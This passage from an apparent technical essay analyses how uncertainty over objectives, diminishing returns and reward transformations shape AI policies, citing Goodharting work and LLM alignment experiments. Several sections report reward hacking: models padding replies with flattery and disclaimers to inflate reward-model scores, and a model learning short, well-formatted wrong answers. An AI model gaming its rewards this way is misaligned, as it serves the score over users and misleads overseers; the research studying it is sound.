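Armstrong offers a different defence of extreme policies in *When Goodharting is optimal*. Armstrong argues that if the robot had two advisers, one who cared only about turns on the left square and one who cared only about turns on the right, both would tell it to maximise whichever objective turns out to be more probable. This assumes that, when they give the advice, each adviser thinks the two objectives are equally likely to turn out more probable.

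Suppose the robot has 100 turns and spends the first in the centre. If it goes to one side and stays there, it gets 99 turns on that side, so each adviser expects 49.5. If it switches sides halfway, each gets 49. If it goes back and forth constantly, each gets 25. Both advisers therefore prefer the extreme policy in advance, although one will object on learning that the other objective is ahead.

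Armstrong points out that the advisers would be just as happy if the robot maximised the less probable objective or picked one at random. Their agreement explains why the robot should stay on one side, but which side depends on the credences. If these are sound and stand at 51% and 49%, following the more probable objective gives the true one an expected 50.5 turns, compared with 48.5 for following the less probable one.

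The advisers' agreement also depends on the shape of the frontier. If crossing the centre took no time, they would be indifferent between an extreme policy and an even split, and on a rounded frontier they would prefer a compromise. In the world with antagonistic squares, which give 1.5 per turn on one objective and −0.1 on the other, each adviser expects 0.7 per turn from an extreme policy. Both would endorse it in advance, even though it is certain to leave one of them with a negative score.

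Armstrong's argument fails if the true objective is less likely than the other candidates to come out ahead. This could easily happen when an AI system learns its objective. The simple proxies people propose tend to omit important features of what they want, and a learning process that favours simplicity will give those proxies more credence than the true objective. If the true objective comes out ahead only 20% of the time, its adviser expects about 20 turns from the extreme policy and 49 from switching halfway. Armstrong would prefer to make the true objective more probable, and considers forcing the agent to be fairer between the candidates second best.

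### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, study a machine that acts for two principals with different beliefs. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green.

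Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. If Alice instead gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27 by their own beliefs. If they agreed that the colours were equally likely, each would expect only 15. The frontier for dividing the cake is rounded, but because their beliefs differ, both prefer the all-or-nothing policy to an even split.

Desai and colleagues prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must multiply each principal's initial weight by the probability that this principal assigned to what the machine has observed. With equal initial weights, seeing red changes the weights to 90% for Alice and 10% for Bob. Alice gets the whole cake if her weight exceeds two thirds, because 30 times her weight is then more than 20. If Alice and Bob were only 60% sure of their colours, one red reading would raise Alice's weight to 60%, and the robot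 would split the cake. A second, independent red reading would raise her weight to 69%, and she would get the whole cake.

In the proof, a machine serving two principals, Alice and Bob, behaves as if a weighted coin toss had decided at the start whether it was in Alice's world with Alice's utility function or in Bob's world with Bob's. It updates its credence in each world by Bayes' rule, so a bargaining weight between people works exactly like a credence in a candidate objective. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, observations never change the weights, and the machine maximizes Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

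Desai and colleagues tested this on a small grid. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would slip. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, but it turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row, which had multiplied the odds in favour of the first principal by about six. When the researchers made the ground slippery, the first move slipped. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

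The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected during each run. In the run without slips, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away, then fell sharply. Desai and colleagues note that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

Agreement based on conflicting beliefs is also weaker evidence that a policy is good. Fleurbaey notes that economists already consider such unanimity potentially spurious. Alice and Bob both accept the bet because each expects to win, but they cannot both be right about the odds. Whichever colour the robot sees, one of them gets no cake, and their combined utility is 30 instead of the 40 they would have had by sharing.

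## Adding diminishing returns to the objectives

A designer who wants compromises can keep the weighted sum and round the frontier by giving each objective's score diminishing returns.

### The robot that keeps crossing

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong gives the robot's two objectives mildly diminishing returns. Once the robot has spent n turns on a square, its next turn there earns

1/(log n + 1)

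instead of 1. With natural logarithms, this is 0.30 after ten turns and 0.13 after a thousand. The robot also discounts later rewards. Without a discount there would be no optimal policy, because the robot would want to spend infinitely many turns on the left and then infinitely many on the right.

For any discount factor below 1 and any positive credences, the optimal policy now visits both squares infinitely often. If the robot instead settled on the left for good, the total value of its future turns there would shrink towards zero as n grew, while the value of a turn on the right would stay the same. Eventually the robot would gain more by crossing over, even though it would lose a turn in the centre.

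The robot can visit both squares infinitely often and still spend far more time on one of them. If we ignore the time spent crossing, it spends each turn on the square with the higher credence-weighted reward. At 50.1% credence in the left objective, it has spent about 1,032 turns on the left by the time it has spent 1,000 on the right. At 60% credence, it has spent about 52,000 on the left by that point, and the right square's share keeps falling.

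Armstrong argues that people fear extreme policies because they know their own preferences are not linear. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. As a test, Armstrong takes two small changes that cancel out and makes each a million times larger, which would typically leave the world much worse. A sum of square roots behaves this way. If friendship and fun are both at 1,000, moving one unit from fun to friendship leaves the sum of their square roots almost unchanged at 63.2, but moving 999 units lowers it to 45.7.

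### Dividing a budget

The rule for splitting a budget between two objectives extends to any number of them and to stronger curvature. Suppose objective i has credence pᵢ and receives cᵢ units of the budget. Its score is

cᵢ^(1−g)/(1−g),

where g measures how quickly returns diminish. At g = 1 the formula involves division by zero, and the logarithm takes its place. Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, use a version that subtracts 1 from the numerator. This makes the change to logarithms smooth and affects no choices.

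One more unit of budget raises the weighted sum by pᵢcᵢ^(−g). At the optimum this amount is the same for every objective, since otherwise moving money between them would raise the total. Each cᵢ is therefore proportional to pᵢ^(1/g), and objective i's share of the budget is

pᵢ^(1/g) / Σ pⱼ^(1/g).

The table shows the favoured objective's share when there are two.

| g | Score | 51% credence | 60% credence | 90% credence |
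|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | Almost linear | 60% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | Square root | 52% | 69% | 99% |
| 1 | Logarithm | 51% | 60% | 90% |
| 2 | −1/c | 50.5% | 55% | 75% |

Only logarithmic scores divide the budget in proportion to credence. In Armstrong's variant of the robot, the effective value of g is 1/(log n + 1), which is also the reward for the next turn. This value falls towards zero as the number of turns grows, so the robot gradually comes to favour the more probable objective.

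The value of g also determines whether an objective gets more or less when it is harder to satisfy. Suppose one objective needs k times the resources to reach the same score. With square roots (g = 1/2), its allocation is proportional to p²/k, so the optimizer spends less on it. With logarithms (g = 1), the allocation doesn't depend on k, because log(c/k) is log c minus a constant. At g = 2, the allocation is proportional to √(pk), so the harder objective gets more.

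This accounts for the results in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, where a variable's value is the square root of the amount invested in it, so investing 200 raises it to about 14. A variable with a one-in-ten chance of mattering gets a hundredth of the money spent on a known one and reaches a tenth of its value. A "stiff" variable with the same chance of mattering, which needs 40 times the investment to reach the same value, gets one four-thousandth of the money and reaches one four-hundredth of the value. If none of the thousand uncertain variables were stiff, they would together take two thirds of the budget.

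### Where the curve goes

Taking the square root of the whole weighted sum would not produce any of these compromises. A larger number has a larger square root, so outcomes that are certain keep the same ranking. On a flat frontier with credences of 60% and 40%, the extreme still beats an even split, because √0.6 is greater than √0.5.

A curve applied to the finished sum does affect choices between gambles. An agent that maximises the expected square root prefers a guaranteed sum of 0.45 to a coin toss between 0.9 and 0.1. But the sum already averages over the objectives that might be right, so the curve cannot make the agent more cautious about its uncertainty over which one is.

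The curve therefore has to apply to each objective separately. An agent that acts over many steps can apply it at three points, which *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) compares. Let **R**ₜ be the list of rewards at step t, **G** the list of discounted totals from one run, and u a function that turns such a list into a single number. Here u takes the square root of each entry in the list and adds up the results, weighted by credence.

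| Criterion | What the agent maximises | Example where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarised expected returns (SER) | u(E[**G**]) | A company that processes many videos a day and cares about average speed and power use |
| Expected scalarised returns (ESR) | E[u(**G**)] | A patient who will have a treatment only once |
| Per-step scalarisation | E[Σ γ^t u(**R**ₜ)] | Car collisions, where injury depends on the force of each impact |

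All three select the same policies if u is linear, but they can disagree if it is curved. Suppose an agent with equal credence in two objectives can choose (1, 0), (0, 1) or the moderate option (0.45, 0.45), or toss a coin to choose between the first two.

| Choice | Weighted sum | Square root of the weighted sum | SER with square roots | ESR with square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
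| Coin toss between them | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.500 |
| (0.45, 0.45) | 0.450 | 0.671 | 0.671 | 0.671 |

SER selects the coin toss because it applies the square root to the expected scores, which are (0.5, 0.5). ESR applies the square root to the scores of each actual outcome, and the coin toss always produces an extreme, so ESR selects the moderate option. The disagreement resembles the one between ex ante and ex post judgments of welfare.

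SER's higher score for the coin toss is hard to justify if the two objectives are rival hypotheses. At equal credences, the true objective has the same chances under the toss as under (1, 0), yet the toss scores 0.207 higher under SER. The two options score equally under ESR. SER makes more sense if the agent will face the choice many times, because its average returns will then approach the expected returns.

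ESR can favor very cautious choices. With square roots and equal credences, a moderate option (m, m) beats the extremes whenever m is above 0.25, even though an extreme has an expected true score of 0.5. With logarithms, the moderate option wins for any positive m, because a score of zero counts as infinitely bad.

Kim and colleagues demonstrate the difference with a simulated taxi that serves two groups of passengers. Under ESR, the trained taxi served both groups in each run. Under SER, it served only one group per run, chosen at random. After three deliveries for the first group, the ESR policy switched to the second group, while the SER policy kept serving the first.

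In a navigation task with three goals, SER produced higher average scores than ESR, but its scores varied more widely between runs. A family of objectives that applies some curvature to each run and some to the averages gave results in between.

Diminishing returns across a whole run require memory, because the value of the next reward depends on what the agent has already earned. Kim and colleagues handle this by adding the running totals to the agent's description of its situation. If f is the curve, each step then earns

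f(total so far + new reward) − f(total so far),

and these amounts add up to f(final total). Armstrong's robot similarly has to know how many turns it has spent on each square.

Per-step scalarisation needs no such memory, but it would not help the robot. Each turn earns either 0 or 1, and the square root leaves both numbers unchanged, so the robot would stay on the left as before.

Mertens and colleagues apply all three criteria to a work schedule in which three employees share three toxic tasks for 30 days. Harm follows an S-shaped curve that rises steeply around 25 units of exposure in a day or 400 in a month. Under the per-step criterion, employees mostly kept to the tasks that matched their skills. By the paper's figures, the most skilled employee would then receive about 17.5 units a day, below the daily threshold, but 525 over the month, above the monthly one.

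ESR rotated the employees and kept everyone near 400 for the month, but sometimes exceeded the daily threshold. SER protected the two more experienced employees and left the third unprotected. An S-shaped curve can favour this because once exposure is far above the threshold, more of it adds little harm. A nonlinear score therefore encourages compromise only where returns diminish. The experiment is a small proof of concept, with three training runs per method.

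Increasing returns have the opposite effect. When Kim and colleagues gave a simulated four-legged robot exponential scores for moving in two perpendicular directions, a policy trained only for the second direction scored 1,222, while one trained on an equally weighted linear sum scored 689.

### Changing what an objective values

In expected utility theory, a utility function already describes an attitude to risk. An outcome with utility 0.5 is exactly as good as a coin toss between outcomes with utilities 0 and 1. Taking the square root of each utility raises the value of the first outcome to 0.707 but leaves the coin toss at 0.5, so the transformed function represents different preferences.

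Suppose the robot's left objective really is linear in turns. A coin toss between 100 turns on the left and none is as good as 50 certain turns. After the square-root transformation, the coin toss is only as good as 25 certain turns. An agent using the transformed score would therefore accept 26 certain turns instead of the coin toss. That would be a serious mistake under the original objective.

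The objection doesn't apply if the original score merely counts something, such as turns, meals or dollars, and the true objective has diminishing returns in that quantity. Curving the score then makes it match the objective better. Armstrong recommends this kind of correction in *When Goodharting is optimal*, where he says the learning process should include diminishing returns if the ideal reward functions have them. His recommendation gives no reason to curve a truly linear objective just to make the resulting policy look moderate.

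Wei Dai, commenting on *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019), worried that hedging would lead an AI whose uncertainty never went away to waste an astronomical amount of resources on values that people might have but don't. Armstrong replied that accepting a known loss can be better than probably maximising the wrong thing, especially if human values have diminishing returns in resources.

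The loss from assuming too much curvature depends on the true objective's curvature. With credences of 60% and 40%, an optimizer using logarithmic scores divides the budget 60/40. If the true objective is linear, this division earns an expected 0.52, which is 0.08 less than the extreme policy's 0.60. If the true objective is a square root, the division earns 0.718, almost as much as the best possible division, which earns 0.721. Assuming no curvature leads to the extreme policy, which earns 0.600 in the square-root case, 0.12 less than the best division.

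### Unknown rates

A designer rarely knows how quickly returns diminish. One commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* thought that using the wrong rate could cause slightly milder versions of the problems that come from ignoring diminishing returns. The commenter added that averaging over several possible rates doesn't solve this, because the candidates whose returns diminish most slowly will probably dominate. Armstrong replied that the designer should renormalise the candidates.

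For example, suppose an optimizer has 10,000 units to divide between two goods, with credences of 60% and 40%. If both scores were square roots, the second good would get 3,077 units. Now suppose that each score is equally likely to be linear or a square root. Putting all the units into one good scores 10,000 on the linear version and 100 on the square-root version. The linear version dominates the average, so the second good gets about one unit.

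Dividing each version by its highest achievable score raises the second good's allocation to about 1,450 units, but this result depends on the method of normalisation. The original scores were already normalised in one sense, since the first unit was worth 1 in both versions. Renormalising therefore helps only if the designer has a good reason to compare the versions over the whole budget instead of at the first unit.

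### The zero point

Adding a constant to an objective never changes what an optimizer chooses if it maximises a linear weighted sum, but it can if the score is a curved function of the objectives. In an example from Kim and colleagues, an agent chooses between returns of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9), and its score is the sum of their logarithms. Under ESR it chooses (4, 4). If it has already earned (2, 0), the totals become (11, 1), (6, 4) and (3, 9), and it chooses (1, 9) instead.

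This makes sense if the first objective has really received two units already. But the same change would occur if someone merely measured that objective from a different starting point.

High starting levels can make an extreme policy optimal again, despite diminishing returns. Suppose scores are logarithmic, the credences are 60% and 40%, and the agent has one unit to spend. If both objectives start at zero, it divides the unit 60/40. If both already have one unit, it divides the new one 80/20, and if both have two, it spends everything on the first objective. An agent whose budget is small compared with the amount already there faces an almost flat frontier, whatever the curvature of the objectives.

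Logarithms are also undefined at zero and below, and training may well push scores that low. Kim and colleagues replace the logarithm with a quadratic curve for values under 1. This keeps every score finite but weakens the protection for neglected objectives. An agent that started with both scores at zero and had one unit to divide between them would split it 80/20 instead of 60/40, and an objective with less than one third of the credence would get nothing.

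### Reward and resources

Diminishing returns can apply to the reward that trains an agent or to the resources it controls. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research group Forethought, recommends training AI systems to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing marginal utility, whatever they ultimately value. Such a system would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100.

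Forethought distinguishes this from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which makes a system averse to risk in its return, the score that training uses to update its parameters. A system can have one kind of risk aversion without the other. Suppose a system's reward is linear in paperclips, but the number of paperclips it can make equals the square root of the dollars it has. The system is then neutral about risk in reward but averse to risk in money. It prefers the $40, which makes about 6.3 paperclips, to the gamble, which makes 5 on average.

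Forethought favours a particular curve, known as constant absolute risk aversion:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where w is wealth and α sets the degree of risk aversion. At α = 0.01, with wealth in dollars, a half-chance of $100 is worth about $38. This stays the same however rich the system is, because extra starting wealth multiplies every e^(−αw) by the same factor. A system with square-root utility would take the $40 if it had nothing, but it would gamble if it already had $10,000.

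The curve can also be almost straight when the stakes are small. At α = 0.000001, a system is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a half-chance of $2,001, but it is very risk-averse when millions of dollars are at stake. Since u(w) never exceeds 1, a gamble's expected utility can't exceed 1 either, however much wealth it offers. Forethought presents the curve as an ideal that real systems could only approximate.

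If we use the same curve for each of two candidate objectives, the favoured one gets a fixed lead of

log(p/(1 − p))/α

units of budget. With 60% credence and α = 0.01, the lead is about 41 units, so the optimizer divides 100 units 70/30 and 1,000 units 52/48. A budget below 41 goes entirely to the favoured objective. Raising both starting levels equally changes nothing, which removes part of the zero-point problem. Raising only one of them still matters, because it has the same effect as lowering that objective's credence.

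An agent can have diminishing marginal utility and still follow expected utility theory. A reader compared the proposal with Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality", which uses geometric averages instead of ordinary ones. Forethought replied that Garrabrant's approach seems to reject the independence axiom, whereas its own is compatible with maximising expected utility.

An agent can be risk-averse about resources and still spend them all on one objective. Suppose an agent has 60% credence in one objective and 40% in another, and each dollar buys one unit of either. If it maximises the expected square root of the credence-weighted sum of the two scores, it prefers a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, then spends all $40 on the first objective. If it instead takes the square root of each score before weighting and adding them, it makes the same choice about the gamble but spends about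 $28 on the first objective and $12 on the second.

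## Experiments with diminishing returns in training rewards

Developers usually build a chatbot by training a network to predict text, fine-tuning it on examples of good replies, and then using reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more likely. The scores come from a *reward model*, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of replies. In the usual Bradley–Terry model of these choices, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where r is the reward and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the *sigmoid* function. If A's reward is one point higher than B's, the probability that a person prefers A is 73%, and if it is three points higher, the probability is 95%.

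A developer who wants replies to be both helpful and harmless can train a reward model for each quality and maximise a weighted sum of the two models' scores. Both qualities matter, so the weights express their relative importance rather than the probability that each is the right objective. The arithmetic of the tradeoff is the same in either case, so these experiments can test whether diminishing returns produce compromises, but they cannot show how an agent should act when only one of its objectives is right.

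### What the KL penalty does

A reward model is least reliable on replies unlike those it learned from, so developers subtract a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model. The penalty is a constant b times the *KL divergence*. To calculate the divergence, one divides each reply's new probability by its starting probability, takes the logarithm, and averages over the new model's replies. Maximising the weighted reward R minus this penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

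(starting probability) × e^(R/b).

Suppose a prompt has three possible replies, which score (1, 0), (0.55, 0.55) and (0, 1). All three start out equally likely. With weights of 60% and 40%, their weighted rewards are 0.60, 0.55 and 0.40. The first row of the table shows the result at b = 0.1, and each of the other rows changes one thing.

| Set-up | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0, 1) | Expected scores |
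|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 60/40, b = 0.1 | 57% | 35% | 8% | (0.77, 0.27) |
| Weaker penalty, b = 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 0% | (1.00, 0.00) |
| Equal weights | 27% | 45% | 27% | (0.52, 0.52) |
| Moderate reply starts at 50%, the others at 25% | 43% | 52% | 6% | (0.71, 0.34) |
| Square root of each score | 19% | 78% | 3% | (0.62, 0.46) |

Without the penalty, the model would always give the first reply. The penalty spreads probability over all three replies without singling out the moderate one. With 60/40 weights and equal starting probabilities, the moderate reply is less likely than the first at every value of b. It becomes the most likely if the starting model already favours it or if the scores have diminishing returns.

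Training on a weighted sum of objectives can also lower one of them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) shows that a small training step makes an objective worse if its score has a negative covariance with the weighted sum across the model's current replies. In the example, the second score is high where the weighted sum is low, so it falls from 0.52 before training to 0.27 afterwards. The covariance changes as the replies change, so an objective can improve early in training and get worse later.

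### Log-sigmoid rewards

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a curved reward from a definition of success. They call a reply good if people would prefer it to a reference reply to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref). They want training to multiply each reply's starting probability by a power of its probability of being good. The formula for the KL penalty does exactly this if the reward is

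u = log σ(r − r_ref).

This curve is almost a straight line well below the reference reward and levels off above it. Suppose people prefer one reply to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At b = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the second reply's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

Wang and colleagues assume that people judge two qualities of a reply independently, given the prompt and the reply. The probability that a reply is good in both ways is then the product of two probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the two transformed rewards. Suppose one reply beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, and another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The two replies have the same total raw reward. After the transformation, training favours the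 balanced reply, because its probability of being good in both ways is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, about 1.8 times the other reply's 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45.

This target suits a developer who needs both qualities. It would be extreme for someone who thought only one of them was the right objective, because a reply certain to fail either test would count as infinitely bad.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using public data from Anthropic in which people compared replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply won if a larger judge model, which the training never optimised against, rated it above the fine-tuned model's median reply on both qualities. The transformed rewards did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, whatever the strength of the KL penalty.

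Part of this improvement seems to come from better compromise. The researchers also tried *best-of-k* sampling, which draws up to 191 replies from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves little room to exploit errors in the reward models, because every reply still comes from that model. The transformed rewards still won more often and selected replies with more balanced scores. The same was true of reinforcement learning that stayed close to the starting model.

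The advantage was much larger in runs that moved far from the starting model, and Wang and colleagues attribute the extra gain to less exploitation. The transformation reduced exploitation even with a single reward model, where there were no objectives to trade off. Models trained on the raw reward overused lists when optimised for helpfulness, and overused advice to see a doctor, lawyer or therapist when optimised for harmlessness. Models trained on the transformed reward did both much less often.

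The best-of-k comparison favours the transformation in one respect, because the transformation's reference reward, the fine-tuned model's median, was also the threshold for a win. Selecting on the transformed reward was therefore almost the same as selecting for wins. The experiment supports using curved rewards when a developer wants balance, but it doesn't measure whether balance is worth the loss in total reward.

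The choice of reference matters as much as the curve. Bradley–Terry rewards have no natural zero, because adding the same amount to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. When Wang and colleagues applied the log-sigmoid curve to helpfulness rewards without subtracting a reference, it performed worse than the raw reward. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve made no difference, as the formula for the optimum predicts.

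### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, started from economics instead of probability. Economists use the *Inada conditions* to describe a good with strongly diminishing returns, where an extra unit adds almost nothing for someone who has plenty and an enormous amount for someone who has almost none. The researchers' transformation sets an acceptable level τ for a reward and treats the two sides of it differently:

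- above τ, the score is ((r − τ + 1)^(1−g) − 1)/(1 − g);
- at or below τ, it is β(r − τ).

The first formula belongs to the same family of curves that Kim and colleagues used, and becomes log(r − τ + 1) at g = 1. The second formula multiplies any shortfall by β. Its slope is constant, so the transformation doesn't reproduce the enormous value that the first units of a good have under the Inada conditions.

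After searching a small grid of settings, the researchers chose τ = 0, g = 1 and β = 2. They transformed only the harmlessness reward and left helpfulness linear. One point of harmlessness is worth two points of helpfulness below the threshold of 0 and at most one above it. For example, suppose one reply scores 5 on helpfulness and −3 on harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 0.5. The first reply wins by 2 to 1.5 if the raw scores are added, but after the transformation its total is −1 and the second reply's is about 1.4.

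The policy and both reward models were copies of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2B, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model judged the replies. Against a model trained on the plain sum, the new model won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons, excluding ties. In harmlessness, 55% of the comparisons were ties, so the new model won about 34% of the total and lost about 11%. The table also shows the results of removing each half of the transformation.

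| Change to the harmlessness reward | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins | Helpfulness ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on low scores and flattening of high ones | 75% | 55% | 52% | 19% |
| Penalty only (g = 0) | 65% | 52% | 60% | 16% |
| Flattening only (β = 1) | 88% | 82% | 7% | 45% |

The penalty accounts for most of the benefit. If ties count as half a win, the penalty-only model's win rate, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, is 58%, slightly above the full transformation's 56.5%. Flattening alone made the model dodge questions, which made it much less helpful. Diminishing returns do not explain this result, because a smaller reward for extra harmlessness should have shifted effort towards helpfulness.

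The penalty-only model beat the baseline on both qualities, so the baseline must have been inside the Pareto frontier. Its replies suggest why. When a user asked for ideas about what makes up a culture, the baseline praised the user, added a smiley face and gave disclaimers that it was not a doctor. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe such filler as a way of inflating the two rewards. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from exploiting the reward models' errors less, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether the transformation picks a better point on the frontier.

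### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a single reward model in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, so they tested exploitation on its own. Their reward, which always lies between 0 and 1, is σ(r − r_ref), averaged over ten reference replies by default. This is the log-sigmoid reward without the logarithm.

They trained Gemma2-2B for one pass through a public set of comparisons, then compared its replies with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. The table shows win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 instructions, corrected for length. A model as good as the starting one would score 50%.

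| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Linear rescaling by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% |

The linear rescaling, which has no diminishing returns, did almost as well as the sigmoid. Dividing a reward by its range has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying the KL coefficient b by that range, so much of the protection may come from making the reward small relative to the KL penalty. Directly increasing the penalty tenfold also lowered the reward model's score while raising the win rate. But the amount of rescaling matters, since dividing by the running standard deviation, which is also linear, gave a win rate of only 0.03%.

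The sigmoid mainly keeps a model from deteriorating after it reaches its best performance in training. Fu and colleagues concede that it does little to improve that best performance. With Llama3.1-8B, training on the raw reward collapsed after a few thousand steps, while the sigmoid kept the win rate above 60%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw reward caused no collapse and the sigmoid made little difference.

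A bounded reward can discourage compromise. The sigmoid is S-shaped, so returns increase below the reference and diminish only above it. Suppose one reply falls short of the reference by 1 point on one quality and 5 on another, while a second reply falls short by 3 on both. The sums of their sigmoids are 0.28 and 0.09, so the lopsided reply scores higher. The balanced reply scores higher if log-sigmoids are summed instead, with −6.1 against −6.3.

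*C-MORAL* (2026) compares linear and non-linear ways of combining several rewards when training a language model to alter molecules and improve their properties. Training on a linear average cut the success rate from 33.7% to 24.2% and lowered similarity, a score for how much of the original structure survives, from 0.58 to 0.35. Training on non-linear combinations left similarity close to its starting level. The linear average clearly neglected similarity, but a poor tradeoff cannot fully explain its results, because the model also became less successful overall.

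### Changing the weights during training

Developers can also get an effect similar to diminishing returns by keeping the rewards linear and adjusting their weights as training proceeds. If training maximizes the sum of pᵢf(Vᵢ), where pᵢ is the credence in objective i, Vᵢ is its average score and f is a curve, then a small training step has the same effect as a step on a weighted sum of the scores. The weights are pᵢf′(Vᵢ), where f′ is the slope of the curve. If f is the square root and the credences are equal, an objective that averages 0.09 gets three times the weight of one that averages 0.81.

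Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, give a different reason for changing weights. They argue that fixed weights provably miss the dented parts of a frontier, and that this is critical for language models because a network's scores depend on its parameters in a highly irregular way.

The frontier for language models probably has no dents for fixed weights to miss. A language model chooses its replies at random, and this fills any dent as long as the network can produce every distribution over replies. *Panacea* (2024) proves, under assumptions it describes as practical, that weighted sums can recover the whole frontier for three common ways of training language models. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for any pair of networks if the developer may pick one of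 them at random for each input. Training can still fail to find the best policies if the relation between parameters and scores is irregular.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their main method raises an objective's weight when its gradient is large, meaning that small changes to the model's parameters could improve it a lot, and when those changes would also improve the other objectives. The table compares this method with fixed weights under three reinforcement-learning algorithms. For fixed weights, it shows the best result on each measure from three sets of weights. Each number is an average over the undominated checkpoints saved during training.

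| Algorithm | Fixed weights: accuracy, tokens, clarity | Changing weights: accuracy, tokens, clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.836, 831, 0.960 | 0.836, 650, 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 0.764, 1,336, 0.850 | 0.802, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 0.830, 824, 0.940 | 0.820, 701, 0.980 |

If fixed weights had failed to reach a dent in the frontier, the new method would have found compromises between the fixed-weight results without beating them on all three measures. Under REINFORCE, it did beat them on all three, so the fixed-weight runs had not reached the frontier, and changing the weights helped the model learn. The model learned conciseness easily, so the weight on conciseness soon fell from one third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. Three sets of weights are also too few to trace a frontier with three objectives.

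A second method in the same paper keeps the weights fixed and multiplies the whole weighted reward by a larger factor when a new checkpoint extends the frontier. Because the factor scales every objective equally, it cannot change how training trades one against another. Standard GRPO also cancels the factor almost completely, because it divides the difference between each reply's reward and the group average by the group's standard deviation. This method had mixed results.

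Lu and colleagues also report that in Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter answers were consistently less accurate, and changing the reward weights gained little.

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how training can get stuck even when the objectives are compatible. Its experiment rewarded a model equally for correct answers, proper format and controlled length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers, which score (0, 1, 1) for correctness, format and length. A correct answer in the same format would score (1, 1, 1), so the weighted sum favours being correct. But once almost every sampled answer is wrong, the model has few correct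 ones to learn from.

The adaptive method raises the weight of any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 60.7% with this method, compared with 37.5% for fixed equal weights and 55.9% before training. The format and length scores were 70% and 69%, compared with 94% each for fixed weights. The equally weighted average of the three measures was 66.8 with adaptive weights and 75.4 with fixed weights. The adaptive weights thus traded format and length for accuracy, which a developer could also do by giving accuracy a larger fixed weight. The result for DeepSeek-Math-7B is easier to interpret, since accuracy rose from 15.9% to 18.6% while format and length stayed near 97%.

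*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses a simple formula to choose the objectives' weights at each step. He and Maghsudi prove that training approaches a *Pareto stationary* point, where no small change in the parameters improves every objective. A policy that is best for a single objective is also Pareto stationary, so this doesn't guarantee a compromise. When Lu and colleagues reimplemented the method for their mathematics task, its accuracy was below 0.40, less than half that of fixed weights.

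### Loss-averse agents in gridworlds

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested curves that penalise losses steeply. Their most successful transformation scores a gain of x as log(x + 1) and a negative value x as 1 − e^(−x), so a gain of 5 scores about 1.8 and a loss of 5 scores about −147. An earlier workshop version, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, justifies the curves by supposing that several moral systems each have some probability of being correct.

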